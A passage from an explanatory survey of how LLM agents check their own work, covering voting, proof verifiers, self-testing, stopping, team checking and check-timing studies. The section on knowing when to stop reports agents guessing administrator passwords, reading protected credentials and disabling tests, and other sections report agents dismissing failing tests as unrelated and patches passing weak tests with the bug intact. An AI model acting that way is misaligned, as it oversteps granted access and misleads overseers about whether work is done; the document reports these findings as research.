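A verifier doesn't have to be very accurate if code can call it often enough and its errors are independent. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier experiments, models that tried to write out the whole solution usually succeeded with up to five or six disks (at most 63 moves) but failed almost completely with more.

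Their system, MAKER, makes a separate model call for every move. Each call contains the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the resulting position. *LEAD* (2026) uses this kind of isolation as a baseline in its puzzle experiments, because discarding the history prevents old mistakes from accumulating in the context.

MAKER then takes a vote. The harness keeps asking for the same move until one answer is ahead of every other by k votes. If the model is right with probability p, and in the worst case all its wrong answers agree, the right answer wins with probability

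pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

Suppose the model gets one move in 1,000 wrong. Without voting, it would make about 1,000 errors over the full puzzle. Requiring a lead of two votes gives a 35 percent chance of finishing without error, and requiring a lead of three gives 99.9 percent. The lead needed for a given chance of success grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three with GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, and it solved the puzzle without a mistake.

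The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but a model that misreads a position once may well misread it again. The harness therefore discards replies that are too long or in the wrong format. Long replies were a sign of confusion. About 10 percent of those over roughly 700 tokens were wrong, compared with about 0.1 percent of shorter ones. In a preliminary test that ran 10,000 steps twice, no step came out wrong both times. Even so, one move in the full run needed 18 rounds of voting. If a wrong answer were the most likely one at some step, more votes would only make the harness more likely to choose it.

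The method also needs a complete list of steps, or a rule for generating them. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and the definition of a step. They chose a puzzle that a short program could have solved because they wanted to test whether models can carry out instructions reliably, and they leave open how a system could find the right steps by itself. Nobody could break the work on the spreadsheet bug into single steps before the agent has found the fault.

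A fixed loop can still work on an open-ended problem if each check waits for a finished piece of work. Google DeepMind (2026) describes such a loop in Aletheia, its mathematics agent. A generator writes a candidate proof and a verifier examines it. A correct proof becomes the output, one with minor faults goes to a reviser, and a critically flawed one goes back to the generator for a new attempt. The designers can set up this loop without knowing how the proof will proceed, as long as there will be one to check. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* that all of this happens in natural language, so the verifier judges an argument rather than running a program. They applied Aletheia to 700 open problems from a database of Paul Erdős's conjectures, and it solved four open questions autonomously.

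In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) later ran two versions of the agent on ten problems from mathematicians' own research. After the loop finished, they put each output through a final review with a prompt written in advance. Both versions produced proofs for the same six problems. On the other four, each version either reported no solution or ran out of time. For each of the six problems, most of the experts consulted accepted at least one of the two proofs, though for one problem only five out of seven did.

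The experts accepted nine of the 12 proofs. Of the other three, one was critically flawed, one was inadequate, and one answered a misreading of the question. All three had passed both Aletheia's verifier and the final review. The review had judged the critically flawed proof to be fixable and revised it, but the flaw remained. Both versions of the agent contained the loop, so the test can't show how many problems the generator would have solved alone. The loop's clearest benefit was that the agents sometimes declined to answer. The researchers designed Aletheia to do this because expert time for checking proofs is scarce, and they thought many mathematicians would accept fewer solutions in return for greater accuracy.

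### The price of checking easy work

Fixed checks require a minimum amount of computation even when the work is easy. MAKER generates at least three answers for every move, even though the first is nearly always right, and almost all of its computation goes on those first three rounds. In Aletheia, even an easy proof has to go through the verifier at least once. Harder problems use more computation because each rejection leads to another attempt. One of the ten problems took about ten times as much computation as any earlier problem, partly because the generator needed so many attempts to pass the verifier.

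For the rules in NOMOS, this minimum hardly matters because each decision takes about three microseconds. A designer can check every tool call without asking which ones are risky. The minimum matters much more when the verifier is a model. PolicyGuide calls its verifier between seven and 12 times per task on average, and tasks take about five and a half times as long as without it. Agent-as-a-Verifier needs tens of minutes to certify a run that took the agent about three minutes, and it slows a working agent roughly tenfold. If the agent rarely gets a kind of task wrong, few errors are serious enough to justify that much checking time. Sun and colleagues suggest varying the amount of checking from case to case, but then something in the system would have to judge during the run where errors are likely.

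## Can an agent find its own mistakes?

An agent has seen every step of its run, which may help it judge where errors are likely. But to find and remove a mistake, it needs several abilities that don't always go together. With the spreadsheet bug, it has to start a check, for example by exporting a sample file. It then has to detect that the last row is still missing and repair the code. It also has to know when to stop, either because the export works or because it can't get further without help.

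*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that models struggled to correct their reasoning without external feedback and sometimes did worse after trying. An agent with a command line can get some of that feedback by running the program and looking at the result.

### From the first complete solution to the last

Luo and colleagues measured how well agents start checks, detect errors and repair them. They ran ten agents three times each on the 89 tasks of TerminalBench 2.1, a version of the command-line benchmark. In each run, they found the first point at which the agent had a complete solution it could have submitted. They replayed the recorded commands up to that point in a fresh copy of the environment and graded the result with the benchmark's official tests. The agents never saw these grades, so the researchers could compare them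 with each agent's own conclusions about its work.

In one run, the agent had to complete a formal proof that addition gives the same result in either order. It wrote a proof and ran the proof checker, which reported an error in one step. The agent corrected that step, and the second version passed. The replay confirmed that the first version was wrong, so this run counts as an error detected and repaired.

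On average, the agents checked their complete solutions in 99.53 percent of cases. The first round of checks exposed 61.43 percent of the wrong solutions, and the agents repaired 49.36 percent of those. When a check reported an error, the solution was wrong 92.65 percent of the time, but when the checks reported none, it was correct only 51.52 percent of the time.

That last figure depends heavily on how many of the first solutions were correct. Only 31.93 percent were, so passing the agent's own checks raised the chance that a solution was correct from about a third to about a half. If an agent got 95 percent of its first solutions right and checked them no better than these agents did, about 98 percent of the solutions it passed would be correct, mostly because so few were wrong before checking.

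The harness doesn't seem to explain why the agents checked their work so often. Terminus-2 is a simple harness that gives the model a terminal and prompts it for an analysis, a plan and some commands at each turn. Luo and colleagues note that its base prompt has no instruction to run tests or inspect the work before finishing. However, they counted even listing a folder to confirm that a file existed as a check, so the 99.53 percent figure is weak evidence that the checks were thorough.

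Agents corrected at least 37 percent of their wrong first solutions, since accuracy rose from 31.93 percent for first solutions to 57.34 percent for final ones. Multiplying the detection rate by the repair rate gives a lower figure, about 30 percent, because the detection rate covers only the first round of checks. Some solutions passed that round with an error that the agent removed later.

| Agent's model | First solution correct | Wrong solutions detected | Detected errors repaired | Final solution correct |
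|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 69.8% | 23.7% | 26.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 21.3% | 66.0% | 32.7% | 46.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.0% | 63.4% | 55.0% | 56.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 57.8% | 71.2% | 77.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.2% | 49.6% | 75.5% | 78.7% |
| Average of all ten | 31.9% | 61.4% | 49.4% | 57.3% |

The stronger agents detected a smaller share of their errors in the first round but repaired far more of those they detected. They aren't necessarily worse at checking, because an agent that avoids obvious mistakes is left with subtle ones, which are harder for any verifier to detect. The stronger agents also gained more from later work. For Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the detection and repair rates gives a rescue rate of about 17 percent, as does comparing the two accuracies. For GPT-5.5, multiplying the rates gives 37 percent, but comparing the accuracies gives about 58 percent.

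The average gain of 25.4 points supports letting agents check their work. Had they stopped at their first complete solution, these agents would have failed two thirds of the tasks instead of 43 percent. But some of the gain probably comes from ordinary development rather than checking. A programmer often writes a rough version to run it and see what breaks, and such a draft would count here as the first complete solution. There was also no comparison group of agents that had to submit without checking, and such agents might have written their first versions more carefully. The gain also doesn't make an agent's decision to finish good evidence that the work is right.

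### Why do an agent's own tests miss errors?

An agent that misunderstands a request can write a test with the same misunderstanding, so the faulty code passes. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *FEATUREARC* with 73 software features that each grew over two to ten stages. At each stage, ten agents received a new request and extended the code they had already written. Hidden tests graded every stage, but the agents never learned the results.

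In 73.8 percent of stages, the last test the agent ran passed. The code from those stages passed the hidden tests of the new behaviour 52.7 percent of the time, compared with 50.4 percent for all stages. When the agent's last test failed, the code still passed the hidden tests 45.2 percent of the time. A designer who accepted work based on the agent's last test would therefore do only slightly better than one who ignored it.

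Broader tests helped somewhat. When the agent's checks covered every listed requirement, 54.9 percent of stages passed the hidden tests, compared with 42.1 percent when they covered only some. But a test can address the right requirement and still expect the wrong result. Wang and colleagues examined 60 stages in which the agent's checks covered every requirement and passed, but the hidden tests failed. In 34, the specification stated the correct behaviour, and in the other 26, the agent could have worked it out from the specifications or the existing code.

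Agents also tended to explain away failing tests. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failing test, the agent said the failure was unrelated to its work or predated it. It could have checked this by running the same test on the code from the start of the stage, but it did so in only 23 cases. Some of these explanations may have been right, since the code often passed the hidden tests anyway.

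Other evidence also suggests that models write poor tests. *REAgent* (2026) counts tests for a bug as correct if they reproduce the bug in the original code, pass with the developers' fix, and don't fail on behaviour that already worked. With a plain request for tests, only 13 percent met this standard. The paper's method, which first works out what the fix must achieve, raised this to between 23 and 46 percent, depending on the model and benchmark. *REAgent* argues that imperfect tests can still substantially improve the final code.

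Even a test written by a project's own developers can pass while the bug remains. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes a bug in Django, a web framework, where a command to flush output (send it immediately instead of holding it back) had no effect. An agent left that command broken and instead made the program flush every time it wrote something. The official test wrote some text, gave the flush command, and wrote more text, but it passed because it checked only whether a flush had happened at some point. The patch also broke any output that could accept text but had no flush function.

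Asking for more tests may not help much if they are this unreliable. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared models on the 500 bug reports of SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 fixed 71.8 percent of the bugs and wrote new test files for only 2.4 percent. Kimi K2 Thinking fixed 63.4 percent and wrote new test files for 97.6 percent. These models differ in many other ways, so the researchers also reran the same models with different instructions.

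When prompted to write a new test file, GPT-5.2 wrote one for nearly every bug and used 20 percent more output tokens. It fixed 359 bugs, the same number as before, though 27 of the bugs were different. When instructed not to write test files, Kimi K2 Thinking used half as many input tokens and fixed 13 fewer bugs. With the same instruction, DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner used a third fewer input tokens and fixed nine fewer bugs. None of the changes in the number of fixes was statistically significant.

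This doesn't show that tests are useless. Each model ran only once per prompt, and the results for Kimi K2 Thinking are consistent with a loss of up to 6.4 percentage points. An agent that writes no new test files can still run the project's existing tests or type a short check into the command line. The test files that agents wrote contained more statements that print a value than conditions that pass or fail, so agents were partly using them to see how the program behaved. The experiment is therefore consistent with the large gains in the command-line tasks, where looking at a program's output counted as a check.

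### Errors that the agent has already accepted

An error that the agent's checks miss often stays in the code permanently. In FeatureArc, agents that had failed one stage did not notice the error during the next stage in 94.9 percent of cases. Model judges labelled the cases, and a person who independently labelled 60 of them agreed with the judges on 56. Claude Opus 5.5, which had the best overall results, missed the earlier error in 95.2 percent of its cases. Agents noticed an earlier error in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of them, so the main weakness was detection.

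This rate isn't directly comparable to the much better 61 percent detection rate in the command-line tasks, because the errors in FeatureArc had already survived whatever checks the agent ran before it declared the stage finished. The next request then gave the agent a new task and no particular reason to reopen the old work. The agents got the new behaviour right 70.2 percent of the time after a stage that passed, but only 22.6 percent of the time after one that failed. The gap was nearly as wide when Wang and colleagues compared agents on the same stage of the same feature, so differences in difficulty between features explain little of it.

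Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested how much outside input changes an agent's results. They built 280 chains of 20 programming requests from the histories of 140 Python projects. Each request started a new conversation, in which the agent worked on the code left from earlier requests but had no memory of them. A chain counted as completed if all the hidden tests passed at the end. Ten agents working alone completed an average of 51 percent of chains.

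After each failed request, the researchers then told the agent only that verification had failed and gave it one chance to repair the work before the next request. Average completion rose to 59 percent, with gains of 1 to 22 points depending on the model. Agents repaired 28 to 60 percent of newly failing tests by the next request, compared with 8 to 30 percent when they weren't told of the failure. Agents could therefore fix many of the mistakes they leave in place if they knew something was wrong.

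Still, only Claude Opus 5.5 repaired more than half. When the researchers kept repeating the message to two of the models, the share of failed requests repaired rose from about 30 percent to between 54 and 59 percent after eight rounds. Naming the failing tests a single time worked as well as about three rounds of repetition. Repairs also increased, by 3 to 9 percentage points, the share of chains in which a previously passing test broke.

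A successful repair helped with later work too. In a separate test with five of the models, the next request failed 3 to 12 percent of the time after a successful repair, compared with 23 to 31 percent after an unsuccessful one. The errors that agents repaired may have been less serious, however, which would exaggerate the benefit.

Occasional false alarms did little harm. When the researchers rejected one in ten correct submissions at random, chain completion fell by at most two points, and the work still passed after about 98 percent of the needless repair rounds. So H, the harm from a false alarm in the break-even rule for a single check, is small apart from the extra computation. The harm adds up if false alarms are common, and rejecting every second correct submission erased most of the gain.

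In this experiment, the message came from hidden tests that a working developer wouldn't have. When a model re-examined the doubtful cases, it attributed 795 of 4,787 failed requests to tests that were stricter than the specification or conflicted with it. The agent could not have found those failures by checking its work against the specification.

Cuadron and Gupta therefore tested whether another model could supply the warning. Each of the ten models judged 2,180 finished implementations, half of them wrong, without knowing who had written them. They were right 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Seven of the models accepted between 77 and 95 percent of the wrong implementations, and the other three rejected between 41 and 58 percent of the correct ones. These were difficult cases, because every wrong implementation had already passed its author's own checks.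 A reviewer is most useful in such cases, but a second model isn't necessarily a reliable one.

### Knowing when to stop

So far, the agents have mostly stopped too early, with errors still in the work, but agents can also go on too long. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 102 repair tasks that agents could normally attempt and broke the environment in one of 12 ways. In one version, the agent had no permission to change the source code, and only a person with administrator rights could restore it. What the user wanted was clear, but the agent needed to recognise that it couldn't finish the task alone.

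For each kind of fault, the researchers defined in advance what evidence would be enough for an agent to stop. With the locked source code, the agent needed to see both a refused edit and then a refused attempt to change the permissions. In runs that needed outside help, eight models gathered enough evidence 98.6 percent of the time, after 7.5 steps on average. They then made an average of 39 more tool calls, and about a third of the runs reached the 80-step limit. The paper calls this the evidence-action gap.

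Besides wasting effort, some agents guessed administrator passwords, tried to read protected credentials, or disabled the tests they were supposed to pass. Every such attempt that the researchers detected in these runs came after the agent already had enough evidence to stop. A limit on how long an agent may continue after repeated refusals could therefore prevent harm as well as save computation.

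The agents could already end a run by marking their work as unverified. When the researchers added a tool for handing the problem to a person, with instructions for using it, the share of runs that hit the step limit fell from 34.0 to 6.7 percent. The share of runs in which an agent made an unsafe request after gathering the evidence fell from 3.89 to 0.68 percent. The agents gathered evidence as quickly as before, so the tool changed how they acted on it.

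A few handoffs were premature. In ten runs, the agent gave up on a fault that would have cleared after two failed calls, and all ten failed. The benefit varied a lot between models. Kimi K2.5 hit the step limit far less often with the tool, but Qwen3-Coder 30B used it in only about a fifth of the runs that needed help.

For that model, the researchers added an external trigger, a set of rules in the harness that detected telltale sequences of failures and prompted the agent to review what it could still do. The agent still decided whether to hand off the task, but it no longer had to recognise the pattern by itself. The share of blocked runs that it handed off rose from 16.3 to 42.5 percent. After each handoff, a script fixed the environment and the agent continued. The share of these tasks it completed rose from 7.6 to 21.8 percent. Its success on tasks with no fault hardly changed.

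### Who checks when agents work in a team?

Dividing a job among several agents can leave none of them checking the finished product. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which a project manager worked with eight coders who each handled one part of a program. One task asked for a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. It was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

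No program could meet both goals, because treating just 27 of the 28 test patients who had sepsis would bring the average to $1,445. The agents therefore had to decide which goal mattered more, given that a missed case would be fatal. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught a share of cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's programs. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and five points or less for the other two models.

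The researchers attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to one another. Agents in teams ran the assembled program on real data less often, so they found fewer of the missed patients. When they found some, they were less likely to try to fix the problem. Some left it to another agent or argued that the result was acceptable. Each coder was following its instructions when it kept to its own part.

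A statistical analysis suggests that failing to attempt fixes mattered more than failing to test the program. Across all five models, single agents had an advantage of 24 points. Accounting for whether any agent tested the whole program reduced the advantage to 18 points. Also accounting for whether any agent discovered the harm reduced it to 17, and then accounting for attempted fixes reduced it to 4. This is a correlation, and the size of each reduction may depend on the order of the steps, but a lack of testing alone can't easily explain the gap.

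Adding reviewers didn't reliably help, even when the researchers told them to look for safety problems in the whole system. A group chat helped only some models. Naming one coder as safety lead, responsible for the finished program and allowed to change any file, worked better. Averaged over the models, this raised the share of cases caught by 26 points compared with an ordinary team, although the effect was uneven for two models. Combining the safety lead with a written safety specification raised the share by 32 points and was the most reliable option.

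In a second task, a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation, the gaps were smaller, between 3 and 17 points. Having both a lead and a specification again helped most, but the agents' checking behaviour explained less of the gap. All the models came from Anthropic, and the scores measure how a team balanced two conflicting goals, which isn't quite the same as finding a mistake. Even so, when dividing work among agents, it makes sense to give one of them the job of testing the whole product and the authority to fix it.

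### Can a model learn to check its own work?

Distillation is a common way to improve a weak model, the student, by training it on examples from a stronger model, the teacher. If the teacher does the whole task, the student sees only how to check the teacher's attempts, whose mistakes differ from the student's own. Luo and colleagues therefore let the student work until it had a complete solution, then handed control to the teacher with the same history and files.

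The researchers instructed the teacher, GLM-5.2, to compare the solution with the original requirements, repair any faults and check again. They also warned it not to take the expected result from the code under test, because such a check can repeat the code's mistake. They kept only the runs that ended in a correct solution, removed these instructions from the record, and trained the student to reproduce the teacher's part of each run. The student's own part stayed in the examples as context, but the student was not trained to imitate it. Runs with a correct first attempt were also useful, because they showed the student how to confirm good work and finish.

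With about 7,500 examples for each of three students, success on TerminalBench 2.1 rose by between 9.74 and 16.85 points.

| Student | Before training | Trained on the teacher's whole runs | Trained on the teacher's continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.6% | 27.7% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 46.4% | 55.1% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 38.2% | 45.3% | 49.8% |

The new method also did less damage to performance on SWE-bench Verified, which was not used in training. Students that learned from the teacher's whole runs lost between 6 and 26 points, while those that learned from continuations ranged from a loss of 2.2 points to a gain of 4.3. In a further test, the smallest student did about four points better when its training examples began with its own attempts rather than the teacher's, but this difference is uncertain because results varied by one to two points between runs.

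Training also made the students' first complete solutions more accurate, by 5.5 points on average, although it covered only what happened after those solutions. The gain from later checks and repairs also grew, by 7.2 points. Because this figure combines detection and repair, it doesn't show whether the students learned to detect more errors or to repair more of those they detected. Better repair is the more likely explanation, given the results of their teacher, GLM-5.2. On its own tasks, GLM-5.2 detected only 54 percent of its wrong solutions in the first round of checks, a smaller share than any of the three students had detected before training, but it repaired 76 percent of the errors it detected.

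## Do well-chosen checks beat evenly spaced ones?

For similar amounts of computation, checks at well-chosen moments have usually beaten regular or random ones, with gains ranging from one or two percentage points to 20. The best-timed checks followed a fixed rule about stages of the work or an external trigger. Agents that decided for themselves when to ask for help asked too rarely and too late, although the few requests they made helped a lot.

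### Several schedules for the same 500 bugs

Zou and colleagues made the most direct comparison, running the model MiniMax-M2.7 on the 500 bug reports of SWE-bench Verified. Their checks compare possible next actions instead of testing finished code. For the spreadsheet bug, the options at one step might be to rewrite the export function, change where its loop ends, or run the existing tests first. Such a check can prevent a bad step but can't show that the fix works.

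In a preliminary study, MiniMax-M2.7 was its own verifier and usually chose among five candidates.

| When the verifier compares actions | Steps checked | Bugs fixed | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 75.5% | 1.00 |
| Every step | 100% | 76.0% | 2.32 |
| Every fifth step | 21% | 75.0% | 1.39 |
| While exploring the code | 41% | 76.0% | 1.68 |
| While fixing it | 9% | 76.2% | 1.35 |
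| While testing the fix | 33% | 76.4% | 1.97 |
| Closing steps only | 4% | 76.6% | 1.29 |
| When the agent calls it as a tool (three candidates) | 99% | 70.2% | 1.40 |
| When the agent calls it as a tool (five candidates) | 99% | 69.2% | 1.97 |

Checking only the closing steps gave the best result at the lowest cost of any schedule, but the differences are tiny. It fixed eight more bugs out of 500 than checking every fifth step. Each schedule ran only once, and the result without checks varied between runs by about 1.4 points, or seven bugs. All six schedules scored within that margin of having no checks, so the study can't show which stage is best to check. It does suggest that checking every step was a waste, since this more than doubled the cost for a gain of half a point.

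The costs given for the four stage-based schedules are also too low, because they leave out the model that read each step and classified its stage. Even without that model's cost, checking 4 percent of steps raised the cost by 29 percent. Checks near the end are probably the most expensive, because the model processes the longest history.

One bug in Astropy, a software library for astronomers, suggests why the closing steps could still matter. In four runs, the agent found the right repair, regenerated a file the repair needed, and passed its own tests. In two of those runs, it then left the regenerated file out of the patch while tidying up, and both patches failed. No check at an earlier stage could have caught this omission.

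Checking every step is expensive because of how providers charge for models. Suppose that in an ordinary run the input costs 4 units and the output 1, for a total of 5. With three candidates at every step, the input for the first still costs 4 units. The input for the other two costs only a fifth of that each, because providers charge less for text they have just processed. The output triples to 3 units. The verifier then reads the history again for 4 units and writes its verdicts for 2. The total is 14.6 units, so the checks would have to make runs 66 percent shorter to pay for themselves. The largest reduction in the main experiments was 19 percent. If the verifier checks only 5 percent of steps, a reduction of 9 percent is enough.

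The two bottom rows of the table are five or six points below the baseline, well outside the noise. They aren't strong evidence against letting an agent choose when to check, because this agent, which had instructions to propose varied alternatives, called the verifier at nearly every step and so hardly chose when to check. When the harness compared three candidates at every step without the agent's knowledge, the agent fixed 76.2 percent of the bugs, six points more than when it called the verifier itself. The number of checks was almost the same in both cases, so their timing can't explain the gap.

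Zou and colleagues blame the need to invent alternatives. The agent with the tool departed furthest from its normal behaviour between 10 and 40 percent of the way through a run, when it would usually be moving from exploring the code to fixing it. With three candidates per call, it finished in an average of 30 steps instead of 46, apparently because it cut its investigation short. A fair test of agent-chosen checking would offer the tool without constantly asking for alternatives.

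### A small model as the trigger

After this study, Zou and colleagues trained the small model they use as an external trigger. In the best version, the model first writes a checklist for judging the agent's proposed action, then scores the action between 0 and 1 in a separate call. The action is compared with alternatives only if its score is below a threshold, such as 0.2.

To train the small model, the researchers collected 500 successful runs by two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. At each step they sampled five alternative actions from weak and strong models, discarded near-duplicates, and executed the rest. GPT-5.6 then scored each action given its result. The small model was trained on 30,000 of these scores, but in use it has to score an action before its result is known.

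Even strong models find this kind of judgement difficult. In one example, an agent had to fix a function that identifies a code repository's type from its address. Two of the five candidate actions rewrote the whole file, and each rewrite would have failed some tests. A strong model judging the candidates picked one of these rewrites. When it could see the result of each action, it picked the other. When it also wrote a checklist first, it picked the action that reproduced the reported bug. Zou and colleagues count this as the right choice, although the agent had already reproduced the bug a few steps earlier.

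They tested the trigger on MiniMax-M2.7 and on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose actions had not been part of the training data.

| Arrangement | MiniMax: bugs fixed | Relative cost | DeepSeek: bugs fixed | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 75.47% | 1.00 | 72.60% | 1.00 |
| Every step, agent's own model as verifier | 75.27% | 3.35 | 72.67% | 3.99 |
| Every step, untrained small model as verifier | 76.40% | 2.26 | 72.53% | 2.03 |
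| Three full runs, agent's own model picks one | 75.85% | 3.50 | 74.30% | 4.19 |
| Trained trigger | 77.20% | 1.09 | 74.27% | 1.13 |

The trigger led to a comparison on 3.43 percent of MiniMax's steps and 3.59 percent of DeepSeek's. MiniMax's gain of 1.73 points is about nine bugs. Results varied by around a point between runs, so chance could explain much of this gain. The researchers had also chosen MiniMax's threshold using 202 of the same 500 bugs. The DeepSeek result is stronger evidence because they fixed the threshold at 0.2 beforehand, and the gain was nearly as large. They tried four versions of the trigger on each model, and all eight combinations did better than no checks, so a small real benefit is likely.

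The cost figures leave out the small model, which reads the history at every step, and twice per step in the best version. A developer who has to rent a machine for it would pay more than the extra 9 percent. It is also unclear whether the trigger fixes more bugs than a fixed rule. With checks only in the closing steps, the agent fixed 76.6 percent of the bugs in a single run, which is too close to the trigger's 77.2 percent to show which is better.

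### How more checking can lower success

A higher threshold makes the trigger fire more often. Zou and colleagues varied the threshold on the 202 bugs, chosen because their outcomes tended to change from run to run. They used a simpler version of the trigger that gives a score but writes no checklist. At the lowest threshold, it checked 0.47 percent of steps, and the agent fixed 72.28 percent of the bugs. Success declined as checks became more frequent, falling to 67.16 percent with a check at every step, compared with 68.48 percent without any checks. Results for these bugs varied by up to nearly four points between runs, so the exact figures are uncertain.

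More checking can do harm because a comparison may replace a good action with a worse one. Such replacements are the false alarms in the break-even rule for a single check, and they become more common as checks spread to steps where the agent's original choice was fine. Zou and colleagues suspect that their training data made the problem worse. The small model learned from very different actions, but in use the candidates all come from one agent and may differ only slightly.

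If so, the small model may be better at detecting a doubtful step than at choosing what to do instead. The researchers tested this by keeping the trained trigger but letting MiniMax pick among the candidates. Success rose from 71.95 to 73.27 percent, while the relative cost rose from 1.24 to 1.29. The gain is smaller than the variation between runs, but the design is sensible because a cheap model can check every step and call an expensive one only when it flags a step as doubtful.

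The simpler trigger fired so rarely that its benefit is hard to judge. Across all 500 bugs, it led to about 106 comparisons, and the agent fixed about seven more bugs than without it. To produce that gain, one comparison in 14 or 15 would have had to turn a failure into a success. That is possible if the trigger finds the moments that decide whether the agent succeeds, but a difference of seven bugs could also easily be due to chance.

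### When should an agent ask a stronger model?

A cheap agent can also ask a stronger model to check its work and give advice. *Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of timing these requests. A fast version of Google's Gemini did the work, and a more capable version could read the full history, assess progress and recommend next steps. Up to four times per run, the agent could get advice before each new instruction, when progress stalled, and just before it delivered its answer. It could ignore the advice.

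| When the agent gets advice | Coding (SWE-bench) | Command line (Terminal-Bench) | Customer service (τ²-bench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 18.0% | 21.3% | 72.5% |
| At the first four opportunities | 34.0% | 35.3% | 87.5% |
| At random opportunities | 28.0% | 30.7% | 85.8% |
| Near the start, at the end and when stalled | 41.3% | 34.7% | 83.3% |
| When the agent decides | 29.3% | 30.0% | 87.5% |
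| When a learned trigger decides | 48.0% | 34.7% | 93.3% |
| Stronger model does all the work | 62.0% | 51.3% | 98.3% |

The learned trigger, ARIA, is a table with 24 entries, one for each combination of the run's stage (four in all), the state of the latest output (clean, containing an error or absent) and whether the agent has already had advice. During about 150 practice runs per benchmark, the system recorded how often the agent succeeded after asking and after not asking in each situation. It subtracted a small penalty for each request and chose the option with the better average. On the coding tasks, the penalty was about 3 percent of the value of a solved task, so a request was worthwhile if it raised the chance of success by more than about three percentage points. The trigger thus applies the break-even rule without separate estimates of the error, detection and repair rates.

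Timing made a large difference on the coding tasks. All three schedules led to between 2.5 and 2.8 requests per run, but success was 28 percent with random timing, 41 percent with a fixed rule and 48 percent with a learned trigger. The learned trigger made more than half of its requests just before delivery. In customer service, it made 82 percent of them in the middle of the conversation, so a rule that suits one kind of work may not suit another. On the more varied command-line tasks, the learned trigger only tied with the fixed rule.

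When the model directing the run could decide when to ask for help, it made between 0.41 and 0.61 requests per run, depending on the benchmark, mostly in the final third of the run. On the coding tasks, 0.41 requests per run raised success by 11 points, about as much as 2.53 requests at random moments. The pattern was similar on the other two benchmarks. The model seems to have recognised some of the moments when it needed help, and its main failing was that it asked too rarely. The comparison isn't exact, because the advice it received entered the run slightly differently and a first request may help more than later ones.

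Asking at the first four opportunities did badly on the coding tasks, probably because it used up the limit before the agent was ready to deliver. When Sowietzki and colleagues raised the limit to ten, success rose to 54.7 percent, compared with 48 percent for the learned trigger, but the cost was about a quarter higher than the trigger's. If advice is cheap enough, asking often can work better than asking at the best times.

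Well-timed advice also doesn't help if the agent ignores it, which was the main cause of 58 percent of the learned trigger's remaining failures on the coding tasks. A model classified the failures, and human reviewers confirmed in a sample that relevant advice had reached the agent. The study used only one pair of models and 40 or 50 test tasks per benchmark, and the trigger was trained on other tasks from the same benchmarks. Its lead of nearly seven points over the fixed rule in coding amounts to three or four tasks per test run.

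Anthropic sells a similar arrangement, in which a cheaper Claude model decides when to consult a stronger one. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 2.7 points higher on a coding benchmark with advice from Opus 4.6 than without it, and cost 11.9 percent less per task. Because the comparison was with no advice at all, it doesn't show whether the gain came from good timing or just from having an advisor. The two versions also had different prompts and reasoning settings.

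Anthropic's product documentation, *Advisor tool*, has better evidence about timing. Models tend to ask for advice too rarely on coding tasks unless the prompt guides them. A reminder before the second turn raised Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate by about seven points, but it had no measurable effect on Sonnet and slightly lowered the success rate of Opus, the strongest of the three. On work where the agent would normally first ask at turn seven or later, the early reminder was associated with a drop of three to four points. Anthropic warns that asking before the agent understands the problem can displace a better request later.

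Stricter instructions had mixed effects too. Requiring Haiku to ask before changing any file raised its success on coding tasks by about 7.5 points but lowered it on web research by about four. A similar rule for Opus added seven to ten points on tasks where it had been asking too little and made almost no difference on a mixed workload. Anthropic recommends that the agent ask after reading a few files and, on difficult tasks, ask again after making its changes and running the tests. Sowietzki and colleagues based their fixed rule on this advice.

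### Cheap checks on everything, expensive checks on doubtful cases

Zou's trigger cannot detect whether the actions it let through were mistakes. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a trigger that can. A quick check, such as a model's confidence score, rates every answer between 0 and 1. A slower check, such as review by a person, decides whether an answer is correct, and the method assumes this verdict is always right. The trigger can accept or reject an answer based on the quick check alone, or call for the slower one.

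They proved that the best policy has two thresholds, provided that the initial score is calibrated. A score is calibrated if, for example, 80 percent of the answers that score 0.8 are correct. Suppose that accepting a wrong answer is as bad as running 20 thorough checks, and rejecting a right one is as bad as running 10. At a score of w, the expected loss is 20(1 − w) from accepting, 10w from rejecting, and 1 from checking. Accepting has the lowest expected loss when w is above 0.95, and rejecting has the lowest when w is below 0.10. Answers that score in between should go to the thorough verifier.

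Calibration alone doesn't make a cheap verifier useful. If 60 percent of answers are correct, a verifier that gives every answer a score of 0.6 is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. With the costs above, every answer would need the expensive check. The savings depend on how often the scores are close to 0 or 1, a property Kiyani and colleagues call sharpness.

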